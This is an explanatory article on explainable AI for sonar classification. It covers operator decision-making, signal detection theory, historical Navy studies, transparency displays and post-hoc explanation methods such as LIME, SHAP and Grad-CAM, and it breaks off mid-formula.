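# Explainable AI for sonar operators

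## What does a sonar operator decide, and where does a model help?

Sonar uses sound to find, locate and identify objects in water, where light and radio waves fade within a short distance. A sonar operator watches and listens to what the equipment picks up and decides whether something is there (detection) and what kind of thing it is (classification). Anything that may be of interest is called a contact until the operator classifies it. Navies and their suppliers now add machine-learning models, programs that learn from labelled examples, to propose answers to both questions. The field of explainable AI tries to show people why a model gave its answer. In sonar, the explanation has to help an operator accept or reject that answer, often quickly, on evidence that would be uncertain even without a model.

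Passive sonar listens without transmitting, so it does not reveal the listener. It gives the direction of a sound far more readily than its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse, or ping, and times the echo. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres a second, so an echo that returns after four seconds comes from about three kilometres away. However, anyone within range can hear the ping, and rocks, wrecks and shoals of fish also return echoes.

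### Classifying a vessel by its sound

A ship's engines, pumps, gears and propeller put sound into the water. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) pick it up, usually in an array, and a processor combines their signals to listen in one direction at a time. The operator gets an overview from a waterfall display, where each new line shows how loud the sea is in every direction at that moment. Older lines move down the screen, so a passing vessel appears as a track. The analyst picks a track and opens its spectrogram, a picture of sound energy by frequency and time.

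Classification relies mainly on two further displays. LOFAR (low-frequency analysis and recording) shows steady tones. The processor cuts the signal into short slices and computes the frequencies in each one. *DeepLofargram* (2019) explains that rotating machinery emits a tone, which appears as a line on the image. DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise) shows rhythm. A propeller makes a broad hiss that grows louder and quieter as the blades turn. *Bio-inspired efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings* (2026) describes the processing, which filters the sound to one band and tracks how its loudness changes over time. The spectrum of those changes has lines at the shaft rate and the blade rate. *Underwater Acoustic Signal Recognition Based on Salient Feature* (2023) treats these two rates as the main criteria for vessel type, because different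 types tend to have different numbers of blades, with fishing vessels having fewer than other surface ships.

An analyst can misidentify a ship when noise hides its shaft rate. A large merchant ship with six blades on a shaft that turns 90 times a minute has a shaft rate of 1.5 Hz and a blade rate of 9 Hz. There is often also a weaker line, a harmonic, at twice the shaft rate, 3 Hz. If noise hides the line at 1.5 Hz, an analyst who takes 3 Hz for the shaft rate will calculate three blades at 180 turns a minute, which fits a fishing boat better than a freighter.

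Navies have made their ships quieter, and *Underwater Target Recognition based on Multi-Decision LOFAR Spectrum Enhancement* (2021) notes that this has made the lines harder to identify. Averaging over a longer time reveals a faint line if it stays at one frequency, but not if it wanders irregularly. Even a strong line may be hard to trace to its source. *A Methodology for Characterizing Underwater Radiated Noise from Submerged Electric Vehicles* (2026) analysed recordings of a small underwater vehicle. The researchers could predict its subsystem frequencies from its specifications, which an analyst at sea does not have for a contact. They matched a group of tones near 5.5 kHz to the update rate of the motor controller. But a clear tone near 1 kHz did not rise and fall in proportion to shaft speed, and they could offer only a plausible interpretation, that the shaft or the propeller load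 excites a resonance.

The analyst ends by writing a short report that gives the vessel's bearing and class, perhaps its shaft speed and blade count, and how sure the analyst is.

### Sorting objects on the seabed

A mine on the seabed makes no noise, so mine hunters use active sonar. A ship or an uncrewed vehicle runs along parallel tracks and sends pulses out sideways. *Bayesian Learning of Occupancy Grids* (2019) simulates such a search in coastal waters, with a beam at right angles to the vehicle's path. After every ping, it updates the probability that each cell of a grid holds an object. Human mine hunters more commonly work from an image, which the processor builds by laying the echoes from successive pings side by side. Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) combines many pings for each point of the seabed, which gives a much sharper image.

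An object that rises above the seabed produces a highlight and a shadow in the sonar image. The highlight is the strong echo from the object's near face, and the shadow is the dark patch behind it, where the object blocks the sound. The shadow often shows the object's shape better than the highlight does, and its length can be used to calculate the object's height. If the sonar travels at altitude A over a flat seabed, and an object at horizontal distance R casts a shadow of length L, the object's height is A × L / (R + L). For example, if the sonar is 10 metres up and an object 40 metres away casts a 2-metre shadow, the object is just under half a metre tall.

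The mine hunter marks whatever might be a mine, then examines each contact's size, outline and shadow and classes it as mine-like or not. A diver or a vehicle with a camera is then sent to identify the mine-like ones. Classification is difficult because many boulders and oil drums are half a metre high, as a mine can be. A cylinder is recognisable from the side but looks like a blob from the end. A half-buried mine casts hardly any shadow, sand ripples break up other shadows, and a slope in the seabed makes the height calculation inaccurate.

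### Hits, false alarms and where the operator draws the line

Reporting a target that is present is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a target when none is present is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of targets that the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-targets that the operator reports as targets.

Neither rate means much alone, because anyone can reach H = 1 by calling everything a target. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, turns the pair into two more useful numbers:

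d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells targets from non-targets. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the operator requires before reporting a target. It is zero when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, negative when the operator requires less evidence than that, and positive when the operator requires more.

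Suppose a mine hunter reports 90% of the mines and 20% of the harmless objects. Then z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.20) = −0.84, so d′ is about 2.12 and c is about −0.22, which means good discrimination with a slight bias towards reporting. If the mine hunter becomes more cautious and c rises to +0.5, but their ability to tell mines from harmless objects (d′) stays the same, H falls to about 0.71 and F to about 0.06. Out of a hundred mines and a hundred harmless objects, misses rise from 10 to about 29 and false alarms fall from 20 to about 6.

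The formulas assume that the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two bell curves of equal width. They also require the number of opportunities for a false alarm. This number is known when a mine hunter has a list of 200 objects, but someone has to guess it when an operator watches a continuous display for three hours, so any d′ for that kind of watch depends on the guess.

### What each error costs

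If a mine hunter misses a mine, ships will use the channel believing it is clear. A false alarm wastes time on an unnecessary dive or vehicle trip. This difference is a reason to set a low criterion, but if it is too low, the team will have to inspect so many boulders that it can't finish the channel.

If an analyst listening for submarines misses one, it may come within torpedo range. A false alarm diverts ships and aircraft from elsewhere, and at worst leads to an attack on a neutral vessel or a whale. Another few minutes of sound will often settle the question, but waiting is risky because the contact may be getting closer.

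Operators do weigh these things, but not all in the same way. For *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*, Wylie and Mackie (1972) had 99 officers and 119 sonar operators from 20 US destroyers rank 17 tactical situations, from routine steaming to war. How certain they wanted to be before reporting a contact depended mainly on how bad they thought a miss or a delay would be, and they agreed closely on that. They disagreed about false contacts: 55% thought a false contact did most harm in wartime, 28% thought it did least harm then, and 17% followed no pattern. Wylie and Mackie attributed this to the lack of any good tactical answer to false contacts, which had led training to give the problem little attention. They also found signs that false contacts have more personal consequences for the operator, who may wake the whole ship for nothing by raising the alarm on a quiet night.

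### The torpedoes that USS Maddox heard

On the night of 4 August 1964, the crews of the American destroyers Maddox and Turner Joy, in the Gulf of Tonkin off North Vietnam, believed that torpedo boats were attacking them. Torpedo boats had attacked Maddox two days earlier, and an intelligence warning on the evening of the 4th had told her crew to expect another attack. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Maddox Report of Tonkin Gulf Action of 4 August 1964* (1964), which the ship's commanding officer signed three weeks later, Maddox evaded at least 26 contacts that her crew took for torpedoes. He judged only the first three valid and attributed the rest to the ship's internal noise, low-flying aircraft, possibly patrol boats, and propeller noise reflected off the rudders.

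Even the first three look doubtful. Robert Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a US National Security Agency history that draws on the signals intelligence, traces the first torpedo report to radar. A radar contact about 6,200 yards away appeared to turn, and the ship's combat information centre took the turn for the end of a torpedo run, although North Vietnamese practice was to launch from under 1,000 yards. The sonar operator noticed a spike of noise but did not himself call it a torpedo. Turner Joy's sonar detected no torpedoes all night. According to the Navy report, however, this type of sonar often missed torpedoes in exercises too, and four men on Turner Joy saw a wake.

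After that, Maddox turned hard to avoid each reported torpedo, the turn made propeller noise reflect off the rudders, and the sonar room reported the noise as another torpedo. In the terms of the last section, the crew's criterion was probably too low, because they expected an attack and a missed torpedo could mean losing the ship. Their sensitivity had probably fallen too, since they had trained at 15 to 20 knots and were now listening at over 30. The captain thought it wrong to question the reports in the middle of an action. The timing of the reports eventually exposed the error, since they came whenever the ship turned.

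It is harder to judge how much harm the sonar error did. The error kept two destroyers in violent manoeuvres for about two hours and helped make an attack look real. Within three hours of the end of the action, President Johnson had approved air strikes on North Vietnam. Hanyok argues, however, that intercepted messages misread by analysts influenced that decision far more than the sonar reports did.

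### An experiment on attention from command

The second half of Wylie and Mackie's study tested whether the importance of a task changes how well operators do it. They photographed the screen of the AN/SQS-26, then the Navy's main long-range active sonar, and projected the slides at the real display's size, one ping every 25 seconds. The slides formed 72 sequences of six pings. A third of the sequences contained only noise, a third had a faint target in the FM part of the display (a pulse that changes frequency), and a third had a faint target in the CW part (a pulse at a single frequency). Eighteen sonar technicians each viewed all 72 sequences in two sessions a week apart, each lasting about three hours.

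The men saw the same slides in both weeks. In the first week, civilian researchers ran the session as an experiment. In the second, the answer booklets carried secrecy markings, and a Navy commander in uniform told the men that the earlier session had been a warm-up, that they would now see recently acquired data, and that the estimate of the Soviet submarine threat depended on their accuracy.

| Pulse | Command attention | H | F | d′ | c |
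|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM | low | 0.29 | 0.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| FM | high | 0.28 | 0.02 | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| CW | low | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| CW | high | 0.46 | 0.11 | 1.13 | 0.66 |

False reports fell by 50% for FM and 31% for CW. Correct reports fell by 4% for FM and rose by 20% for CW. The values of c here come from applying the formula above to the two rates. Wylie and Mackie used an older measure, β, the ratio of the likelihoods of target and noise at the point where the operator starts to report. By that measure, caution rose for both pulses, but β grows with d′ even when c stays the same. For CW, operators became better at telling targets from noise, while their caution, as measured by c, hardly changed. This improvement was surprising because earlier laboratory studies that paid people for right answers had usually changed the criterion but not sensitivity.

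The values in the F column, and therefore d′ and c, depend on the assumption that each operator had 100 chances to make a false report on each pulse type. Wylie and Mackie defend this number only as the right order of magnitude. The drop in false reports does not depend on it. A worse problem is that low attention always came first, so some of the gain may well be due to practice. Wylie and Mackie argue that practice can have had little effect, because the men knew the display and nobody told them their scores. But two of the eighteen had no experience with the display, all of them saw identical slides twice, and no group did the task twice under low attention.

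The slides also lacked what troubles operators most at sea, objects that return real, persistent echoes but are not submarines. Every false report in the experiment came from noise, but Wylie and Mackie write that in the ocean noise is a very minor source of false contacts compared with these objects. Detecting such an object is not a mistake, but the operator then has to classify it.

### Where models come in

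Some models process the sonar image before the operator sees it. *DeepLofargram* trains a neural network, a model with many layers of learned numerical weights, to recover frequency lines that wander or are too dim to see, and tests it on simulated data. This could help analysts, but they cannot check a recovered line against the raw image if it was invisible there. Other models suggest the vessel's class. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects or classifies objects in sensor data and reports them to an operator. In mine hunting, it marks contacts on the seabed image for the mine hunter to accept or dismiss.

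Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated SensorMAX, a system that helps helicopter crews hunt submarines, with the US Navy in the summer of 2026 at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise off Hawaii. Two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating buoys that carry hydrophones, and SensorMAX monitored the sound and helped the crews identify targets. According to the company, a crew can manage up to eight buoy feeds at once, twice as many as before. When a new sound turns up, operators label it, retrain the model on the ground in under five minutes and send a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* adds that the system uses a general model for spectral data, which Lockheed calls its Spectral Foundation Model.

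The performance claims all come from the manufacturer. In *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, Fabey quotes a Lockheed engineer who says that SensorMAX cut seven and a half minutes from initial detection, when the team had hoped for five. That figure comes from an earlier trial against a standard training target, not from RIMPAC. Peck, who covered the demonstration for the military press, also attributes the numbers to the company. Lockheed's announcement gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot calculate d′ for the system or tell whether it saves time through better discrimination or just a lower criterion. The announcement also does not describe what, if anything, the crew can see of the basis for a label.

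Those grounds matter more with a system of this kind. An operator watching eight feeds will look at what the model flags, and a contact it doesn't flag may never be seen by a person. Operators' labels also go straight back into training, so if someone mislabels a noise during combat, as Maddox's crew did, the error could reach the helicopter's model a few minutes later.

### Reasons that are the model's own, and reasons worked out afterwards

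An interpretable model reaches its answer by steps that a person can follow. A classifier might, for example, measure the shaft rate and the blade rate from the DEMON display, divide the blade rate by the shaft rate to get the number of blades, and label anything with three blades and a fast shaft a fishing vessel. That calculation is its explanation. For the freighter above, it would measure a shaft rate of 3 Hz and a blade rate of 9 Hz, calculate three blades, and wrongly label the ship a fishing vessel. But an analyst who can make out a faint line at 1.5 Hz will see that the classifier got the shaft rate wrong.

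Neural networks usually work differently. The network takes in a whole spectrogram or sonar image, and no single weight in it stands for a propeller or a shadow. To explain its output, a separate method estimates afterwards which parts of the input mattered, for instance by colouring them in a heat map. This is called a post-hoc explanation. It may not match what actually determined the output, and researchers call the closeness of the match faithfulness. For example, an explanation could highlight the blade-rate line, where an analyst would look, when the network had in fact learned to recognise a background hum at the site where all the fishing boats were recorded. The problem can remain even when the inputs are familiar. *Underwater Acoustic Signal Recognition Based on Salient Feature* reduces the DEMON spectrum to five measurements that an analyst could check, but if a network then combines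 them, the analyst still cannot see how much each one affected the output.

Analysts use opaque neural networks for their accuracy. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) reports that these networks have substantially improved classification on ShipsEar and DeepShip, two public collections of vessel noise, whereas methods built on expert-designed features struggle when noise hides weak tones or the signal changes over time. It adds that better accuracy does not in itself explain the physical evidence. The case for using a network is therefore strongest when signals are faint or changing, which is also when the analyst has the least evidence to check its output against.

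## What does an operator need to know about a model's output?

Sonar operators find it hard to say what an explanation should contain, because much of their skill is unspoken. Mackie (1974) summarises seven years of experiments for the US Navy in *Research on Factors Influencing the Interpretation of Sonar Signals*, and reports that even the most proficient operators struggle to say precisely what they react to when they recognise a clue in a signal. Researchers therefore study the question indirectly, by asking about past decisions, having operators compare sounds, measuring what makes them more accurate, or showing them mock-ups.

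### Two ways to interview an expert

In the Critical Decision Method, an interviewer asks an expert about a difficult decision the expert really made. The expert first tells the whole story. They then put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have decided differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what else it might have meant, what information was missing, and what a less experienced person would have done. A sonar analyst might recall calling a contact a merchant ship and changing the answer ten minutes later. The interviewer would ask which sound prompted the change and whether it had been there all along. The method keeps experts from reciting the training manual, but an expert who knows the outcome may remember a doubt as stronger than it was.

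The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly developed in the 1950s, brings out distinctions that people use without naming them. The interviewer presents three items and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Suppose an analyst listens to a freighter, a ferry and a trawler, and answers that the freighter and the ferry have a steady beat while the trawler's beat surges. "Steady–surging" is a construct, a scale with two ends. The interviewer repeats the question with other sets of three to find more constructs, and the analyst then rates every recording on every scale. In this invented grid, 1 is the left end of each scale and 5 is the right end.

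| Construct | Freighter | Ferry | Trawler | Patrol boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady–surging | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow–fast | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Deep–high | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Adding up the differences between two columns gives a rough measure of how unlike two vessels sound to this analyst. The ferry is 3 points from the freighter (0 + 2 + 1) and 4 points from the trawler (4 + 0 + 0). The ferry's and trawler's ratings differ only on the beat, so an explanation of why a contact is a ferry and not a trawler would have to mention it. The other two rows rise and fall together, which suggests that "slow–fast" and "deep–high" may be two names for the same distinction.

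Comparing sounds in threes has its own problems. The number of sets grows quickly, from 35 for seven recordings to 364 for fourteen. Mackie's team tried a related method, in which listeners picked the most similar and least similar pair in each set. Some of the differences that stood out most to people without sonar experience were loudness, background noise and signal strength, which have little to do with vessel type. Experienced operators, on the other hand, might recognise the vessels and group them by type, regardless of how they sounded. Some listeners noticed that their attention had moved to a different feature partway through a set.

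### From analysts' words to a display

For *Classifying Vessels Using Broadband Sonar* (2020), McCabe, Baber and Stone started with an interview with one expert and a report on a 2015 collision between a Royal Navy submarine and a fishing vessel. Broadband sonar covers a wide range of frequencies, and analysts use it to classify vessels largely by ear. The paper suggests using past satellite transmissions about fishing vessels to build AI support. A record of where fishing boats usually work would give an analyst some evidence independent of the sound, although one interview cannot show how many analysts would want it.

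McCabe's doctoral thesis, *Future human-system interaction techniques to influence perceived trust* (2024), used Critical Decision Method interviews to study how experts deal with uncertain information, and repertory grids to compare how they classify with how novices and other submarine crew do. In the same line of research, experienced sound engineers described what they heard and saw in hydrophone recordings. Sound engineers have trained ears but do not classify ships, so the comparison helps to separate sonar knowledge from listening skill. The aim was to find each group's frame, the mental structure into which people fit what they perceive. An analyst has to work out what kind of vessel is making a sound and which way it is moving. A sound engineer could accurately describe the same recording as hissy, distant or heavy in the bass, but those words would not distinguish a trawler from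 a ferry.

The analysts' constructs became the basis of VINAS (Visual, Intelligent Narrative of Autonomous systems). According to the thesis abstract, the display uses the constructs to explain how an autonomous classifier reached its decision, so that the operator can evaluate it. It therefore has to show the proposed class, the features that analysts listen and look for, and how those features lead to the class. Using the invented grid above, such a display could place a new contact at 4 on the steady–surging scale and show that trawlers usually fall between 4 and 5 and ferries between 1 and 2. An analyst who hears a steady beat then has a specific reason to reject the trawler label. McCabe reports that VINAS raised both performance and trust in two experiments.

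An explanation in familiar words can still be unfaithful. For example, a neural network could choose the class on other grounds, and a separate program could then work out the position on the steady–surging scale. Some words also work better than others. Navy instructors in the 1970s taught that cargo ships sound more "laboring" and warships more "charging". Mackie's team had people without sonar experience rate fourteen 15-second recordings on about thirty descriptive words, and only "hiss", "high-pitched", "pulsing" and "squeal" gave consistent results. In a similar test with experienced operators, each class of vessel had a somewhat distinctive profile, but the profiles overlapped too much to be useful for classification.

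### Clues, examples and suggestions

Mackie's experiments also measured what helps operators classify. Experienced submarine sonar operators classified each recording four times, with more information every time. After hearing ten seconds, they were right 39% of the time. After listening for as long as they wanted, up to five minutes, they reached 44%. They then had to decide whether each of eight standard clues was present and count the propeller beats. This raised their accuracy to 49%. Finally, a computer displayed the correct clues and beat count, and they reached 57%.

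The operators always took these steps in the same order, so part of the gain may come from extra listening. But even when shown the correct clues, they chose the wrong class 43% of the time, partly because threatening and harmless vessels can produce similar signals, and partly because operators may not know what a set of clues implies. In an experiment with novices, a group that learned a step-by-step logic for getting from clues to a class ended 19% above chance, while groups that trained for the same 15 hours without it ended about 10% above. An operator who sees a model's evidence therefore also needs to see how that evidence leads to the class and which other classes it would fit.

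Operators can go months or years without hearing a particular type of vessel, and they never learn the true identity of many contacts, so they can repeat a mistake for a long time. Mackie's team built a 20-channel tape deck that let operators play recordings of known vessels next to an unknown one. Experienced operators classified significantly better with it. Those who had scored below average without it improved most, though low scorers tend to improve on a second test anyway. A modern display could play the closest matching recordings from each of the model's top two classes.

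A label can change what an operator hears. In another experiment, experienced operators listened to recordings and reported the clues they noticed. The researchers suggested a vessel type for every recording, correct for half and plausible but wrong for the rest. The suggestions influenced which clues the operators reported, and the reports partly followed stereotypes of the vessel types. A model's label could have the same effect. An analyst who reads "trawler" on the screen may hear the beat surge and count this as independent support, when the label produced the impression. The experiment used only sound, but Mackie expected visual displays to have the same problem. If analysts have time, they could guard against it by listening before they look at the label.

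### What the watch allows

*Critical Factors in Sonar Operation* (Kobus and Lewandowski, 1991) reports a survey of 538 US Navy sonar operators, 174 from submarines and 364 from surface ships. All had spent at least a year at sea. They rated 25 aspects of the job from 1 (not important) to 5 (of critical importance). Staying alert rated highest, averaging 4.58. Combining what they heard with what they saw averaged 4.33, well above the ability to see weak signals (3.61) or hear them (3.48). Asked whether they relied on sound or vision for critical decisions, more than half wrote that they needed both. In a sample of 200 operators who listed what caused them stress, 64% named fatigue.

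The survey covered sonar work in general, long before today's classifiers, and it recorded what people thought mattered rather than what improved their decisions. Still, the ratings suggest that a picture alone is an incomplete explanation. If a heat map marks a band on a spectrogram, the operator should also be able to hear that band. The explanation also has to be short, because the operator may be tired and near the end of a watch.

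Operators may also never use features that designers add. In *Sonar Operators' Attitudes and Beliefs*, Abrams, Sheposh and colleagues (1977) tested 41 operators from five destroyers on the AN/SQQ-23, a new sonar installed three to nine months earlier. Although 78% of them had taken the operator's course, the average score was 53%, and nobody used all the features correctly. Operators would probably have the same difficulty with an explanation panel that has many controls. Those who scored well on the test liked the system more, though it is unclear which caused the other.

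### Working out where the contact is

A submarine's crew needs to know a contact's range, course and speed as well as its class. Operators of passive sonar estimate the first three from how the contact's direction, or bearing, changes over time, which is called target motion analysis. If the contact is at range R, and its speed across the line of sight relative to the submarine is v, its bearing changes at v / R radians per second. A vessel 10 km away with a v of 5 metres a second produces a change of 0.0005 radians per second, or about 1.7 degrees a minute. A vessel 1 km away that is travelling almost parallel to the submarine at nearly the same speed, with a v of 0.5 metres a second, produces the same change.

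An article from the Naval Submarine League describes how non-experts misread a slowly changing bearing. They often assume that the contact is distant, unless it is on the submarine's bow, and fail to test the less likely possibility that it is close and on a parallel course. Experts keep moving between the plots, the fire-control consoles and the sonar, and look at other contacts as well as the one that interests them.

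Chen (2007), in *Interface Design for Sonobuoy Systems*, observed that sonar sensors and processing had improved greatly while designers had put little effort into displays. Fay (2023), in *Human-Machine Interfaces for Future Submarine Control Rooms*, analysed the separate jobs of sonar and target motion analysis and merged their screens into one interface, GIST (Graphically Integrated Sonar and Target Motion Analysis). Fay concluded from the analysis that displays should spare the operator's working memory and that software should do more of the target motion analysis, but that operators should have to verify the values in a solution and should still have opportunities to learn.

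GIST followed ecological interface design, which makes the physical constraints of the work visible on the screen. Fay compared it with the current style of interface and with a "Mashup" that followed user-centred design, which starts from users' needs and preferences. GIST improved performance and usability and reduced workload compared with the current interfaces. Participants rated the Mashup easier to use and less demanding than GIST, and were better at assigning trackers, the software markers that follow contacts, when they used it. But they placed other vessels more accurately with GIST. Operators may likewise prefer explanations that do not improve their decisions, so designers need to measure both what operators prefer and how well they decide.

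### What Coast Guard watchstanders asked for

*Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that asked people what they wanted from explainable AI, though not for sonar. The participants included watchstanders in Boston, who answer distress calls and coordinate searches. The researchers observed a simulated rescue and had every participant write down at least ten ideas for AI or automation. The watchstanders voted for automatic data entry. They then drew storyboards of AI doing a task well and badly, which the researchers turned into mock-ups. One mock-up showed a draft summary of a call and highlighted the words in the transcript that it came from. Another underlined words that the speech recognition software may have transcribed wrongly, such as "no, ours" where the caller had said "no oars".

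The watchstanders liked being able to check a summary directly against its source, and they liked the word "suggested" beside the options. They worried about callers' privacy, safety in life-or-death cases, time lost correcting the AI, and who would be liable if it failed. One request was to remove the live transcript during a call, because it could distract or bias the person listening. Mackie's operators heard clues that fitted a suggested vessel type, which is some reason to take the worry about bias seriously.

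Sonar operators probably also need to check the source, but it will help them less. A watchstander can replay a call and often settle whether the caller said "oars". A sonar analyst who replays the recording hears the same faint, noisy sound that made the contact difficult. The analyst needs more help with other possible causes of the sound. The Coast Guard mock-ups were not working software, so the watchstanders' approval is not evidence that they would make better decisions with them.

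### Three levels of transparency for one contact

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a general checklist of what to show the person supervising an automated system. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes the model, which is meant to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on software when a human remains responsible for the results. Level 1 covers what the system is doing, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 its predictions and how it might be wrong.

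The six-bladed freighter from the previous section shows how the levels apply to sonar. Noise again hides its shaft rate of 1.5 Hz, and a classifier labels the ship a fishing vessel. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | What it covers | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, current activity, progress and performance | The classifier has processed four minutes of sound from this bearing. Its label is "fishing vessel". |
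| 2 | Reasoning, and the conditions and constraints that affect it | The classifier took the 3 Hz line as the shaft rate and the 9 Hz line as the blade rate, which gives three blades. Noise is heavy below 2 Hz. |
| 3 | Projected outcome, uncertainty, limitations and past performance | The probability of a fishing vessel is 70%. In noise like this, the classifier has often labelled merchant ships as fishing vessels. The label may change if the noise falls. |

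With level 1 alone, the operator can only accept or reject the label. Level 2 shows the weak step, which is choosing the 3 Hz line as the shaft rate. Level 3 shows that this kind of mistake has happened before. Cha and colleagues discuss displays for a planning system and a robot, but a classifier, unlike either of these, has no plan to carry out. A sonar operator also needs to know the rival classes and which observation would distinguish them, and the three levels do not explicitly include either.

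### Five questions about a contact

Put together, the interviews, experiments and transparency model suggest that an operator has five questions about a proposed class:

- What evidence led to it? The answer should be something the operator can find in the data, such as the lines at 3 Hz and 9 Hz, and can hear as well as see. A general statement that the model relied on "propeller features" gives the operator nothing to check.
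- What else could it be? Here the main alternative is a merchant ship. If the evidence fits two classes equally well, it gives no reason to choose between them, however clearly the display presents it.
- How sure is the model? A figure of 70% is useful only if the model is right about 70 times in 100 when it gives that figure. The operator also needs to know where the other 30% lies, since a merchant ship and a submarine call for very different responses.
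- Do the conditions resemble the training data? A model that learned mostly from fishing boats in quiet, shallow water may give a confident but worthless label in a noisy strait. Operators cannot search a training set during a watch, so the display would have to make the comparison for them, for instance by showing how many merchant ships the model learned from at this noise level.
- What observation would settle it? A shaft rate of 1.5 Hz can also produce harmonics at 4.5 Hz and 7.5 Hz, which are not multiples of 3 Hz. Finding either would point to the merchant ship, even while noise hides the line at 1.5 Hz. Finding neither would prove little, because harmonics can be weak. The operator could then ask for the submarine to slow down and make less noise, or wait for the contact to come closer.

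Some of these questions have more support than others. Mackie's experiments bear directly on the questions about evidence and alternatives, and the Coast Guard watchstanders asked to see the source of a summary. The question about training data comes mainly from how learned models fail, and sonar operators in the 1970s and in 1991 had little reason to raise it. An operator will not want all five answers for every contact, and the label may be enough for a ferry on its usual route.

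### What developers and commanders need

Haque and colleagues note that an explanation's usefulness depends on the viewer's role, technical knowledge and goals. A developer wants to know how a model behaves over thousands of recordings, and has days to find out. Haque and colleagues mention a model for identifying fish species, which an explanation might reveal to be relying on the identification numbers of boats in the pictures. A developer could change the training images and rerun the tests. An operator who discovers such a fault during a watch can only discount the label and rely on other evidence.

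A commander deciding what the ship does next needs to know whether the contact could be a threat, how close it might be, how soon the answer could become clearer, and what happens if the label is wrong. These matter more than the exact frequency of a line. For example, a trawler's nets are a danger to a submarine even when the trawler itself is some distance away.

The commander also depends on information reaching the control room. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville collided with the fishing vessel Ehime Maru. Fay cites the official investigation, which found that a control-room display unit for repeating sonar data was not working. The failure reduced the sonar data available there and was one reason the crew were unaware of the other ship. A classifier's uncertainty can similarly fail to reach the commander if the sonar operator sees "fishing vessel, 70%, possibly a merchant ship" and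 the commander hears only "fishing vessel".

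## How can a sonar-image classifier show what it relied on?

When a neural network labels a seabed contact as a mine, the usual explanation is a heat map showing how much each region of the image influenced the label. Some methods estimate this influence by hiding parts of the image and running the network again. Others calculate it from the network's internal values, which is usually faster but requires access to those values. All of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after the network has chosen a label, so any map may misrepresent what the network relied on.

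### Hiding one part at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. In an invented example, a classifier gives a contact a mine score of 0.90, and a developer then hides one part of the image at a time.

| Hidden part | Mine score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Shadow | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Highlight | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Sand ripples | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The score depends most on the shadow, less on the highlight, and hardly at all on the ripples. If the classifier reports a mine at 0.50 or above, then of these changes, only hiding the shadow would reverse the label. This would matter to a mine hunter who can see that the shadow falls across a dip in the seabed, which distorts the shadow's length.

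The test doesn't show which feature of the shadow mattered. The classifier could be relying on the shadow's length, its outline, or just a dark patch of roughly the right size, in which case a boulder might also score 0.90. The test also doesn't prove that the classifier ignores ripples. If ripples cover most of the image and the developer hides only one patch, the classifier can still use the rest.

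The falls are also not shares of the score, even though they add up to 0.87, which is close to the full 0.90. Suppose the score is 0.30 when the developer hides the shadow and the highlight together. The joint fall is then 0.60, not the 0.85 you get by adding their separate falls, because hiding the shadow lowers the score by 0.50 when the highlight is visible but by only 0.25 when it isn't.

### LIME and SHAP

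LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many combinations of regions. The software divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes a few hundred copies of the image, hides a random set of superpixels in each, and gets the classifier's score for every copy. It then looks for a simple sum that predicts the scores from which regions are visible:

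g(s) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ is 1 if region 1 is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and so on for all K regions. The software chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ π(s) × [f(s) − g(s)]² + Ω(g), where π(s) = exp(−D(s)² / σ²)

f(s) is the classifier's actual score for a copy, and D(s) is the copy's distance from the original image. Copies closer to the original count more, and σ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many regions. The heat map shows the regions with the largest weights.

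If the shadow and the highlight are the only regions, there are four possible copies, which score 0.90, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.30. If all four count equally, LIME gives the shadow a weight of 0.375, the average of 0.50 and 0.25, and the highlight 0.225. If copies close to the original count far more, the weights move towards 0.50 and 0.35. Two developers who choose different values of σ can therefore get different maps from the same classifier and image.

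SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts with every region hidden, reveals them one by one in every possible order, and averages how much each region raises the score. The shadow raises the score from 0.30 to 0.55 when revealed first and from 0.40 to 0.90 when revealed second, so its average is again 0.375. The highlight's average is 0.225. Together they make 0.60, the difference between the scores for the full image and the image with both regions hidden. SHAP guarantees that the contributions add up this way, but LIME does not. Ten regions already have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice the software approximates the averages.

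### Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and integrated gradients

A convolutional network, the standard type for images, turns a picture into many small grids called feature maps. Each one records where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) usually takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer and works out how much the mine score y would rise if each cell's value rose slightly. This rate is the gradient. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells of feature map A_k gives the map's weight:

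α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

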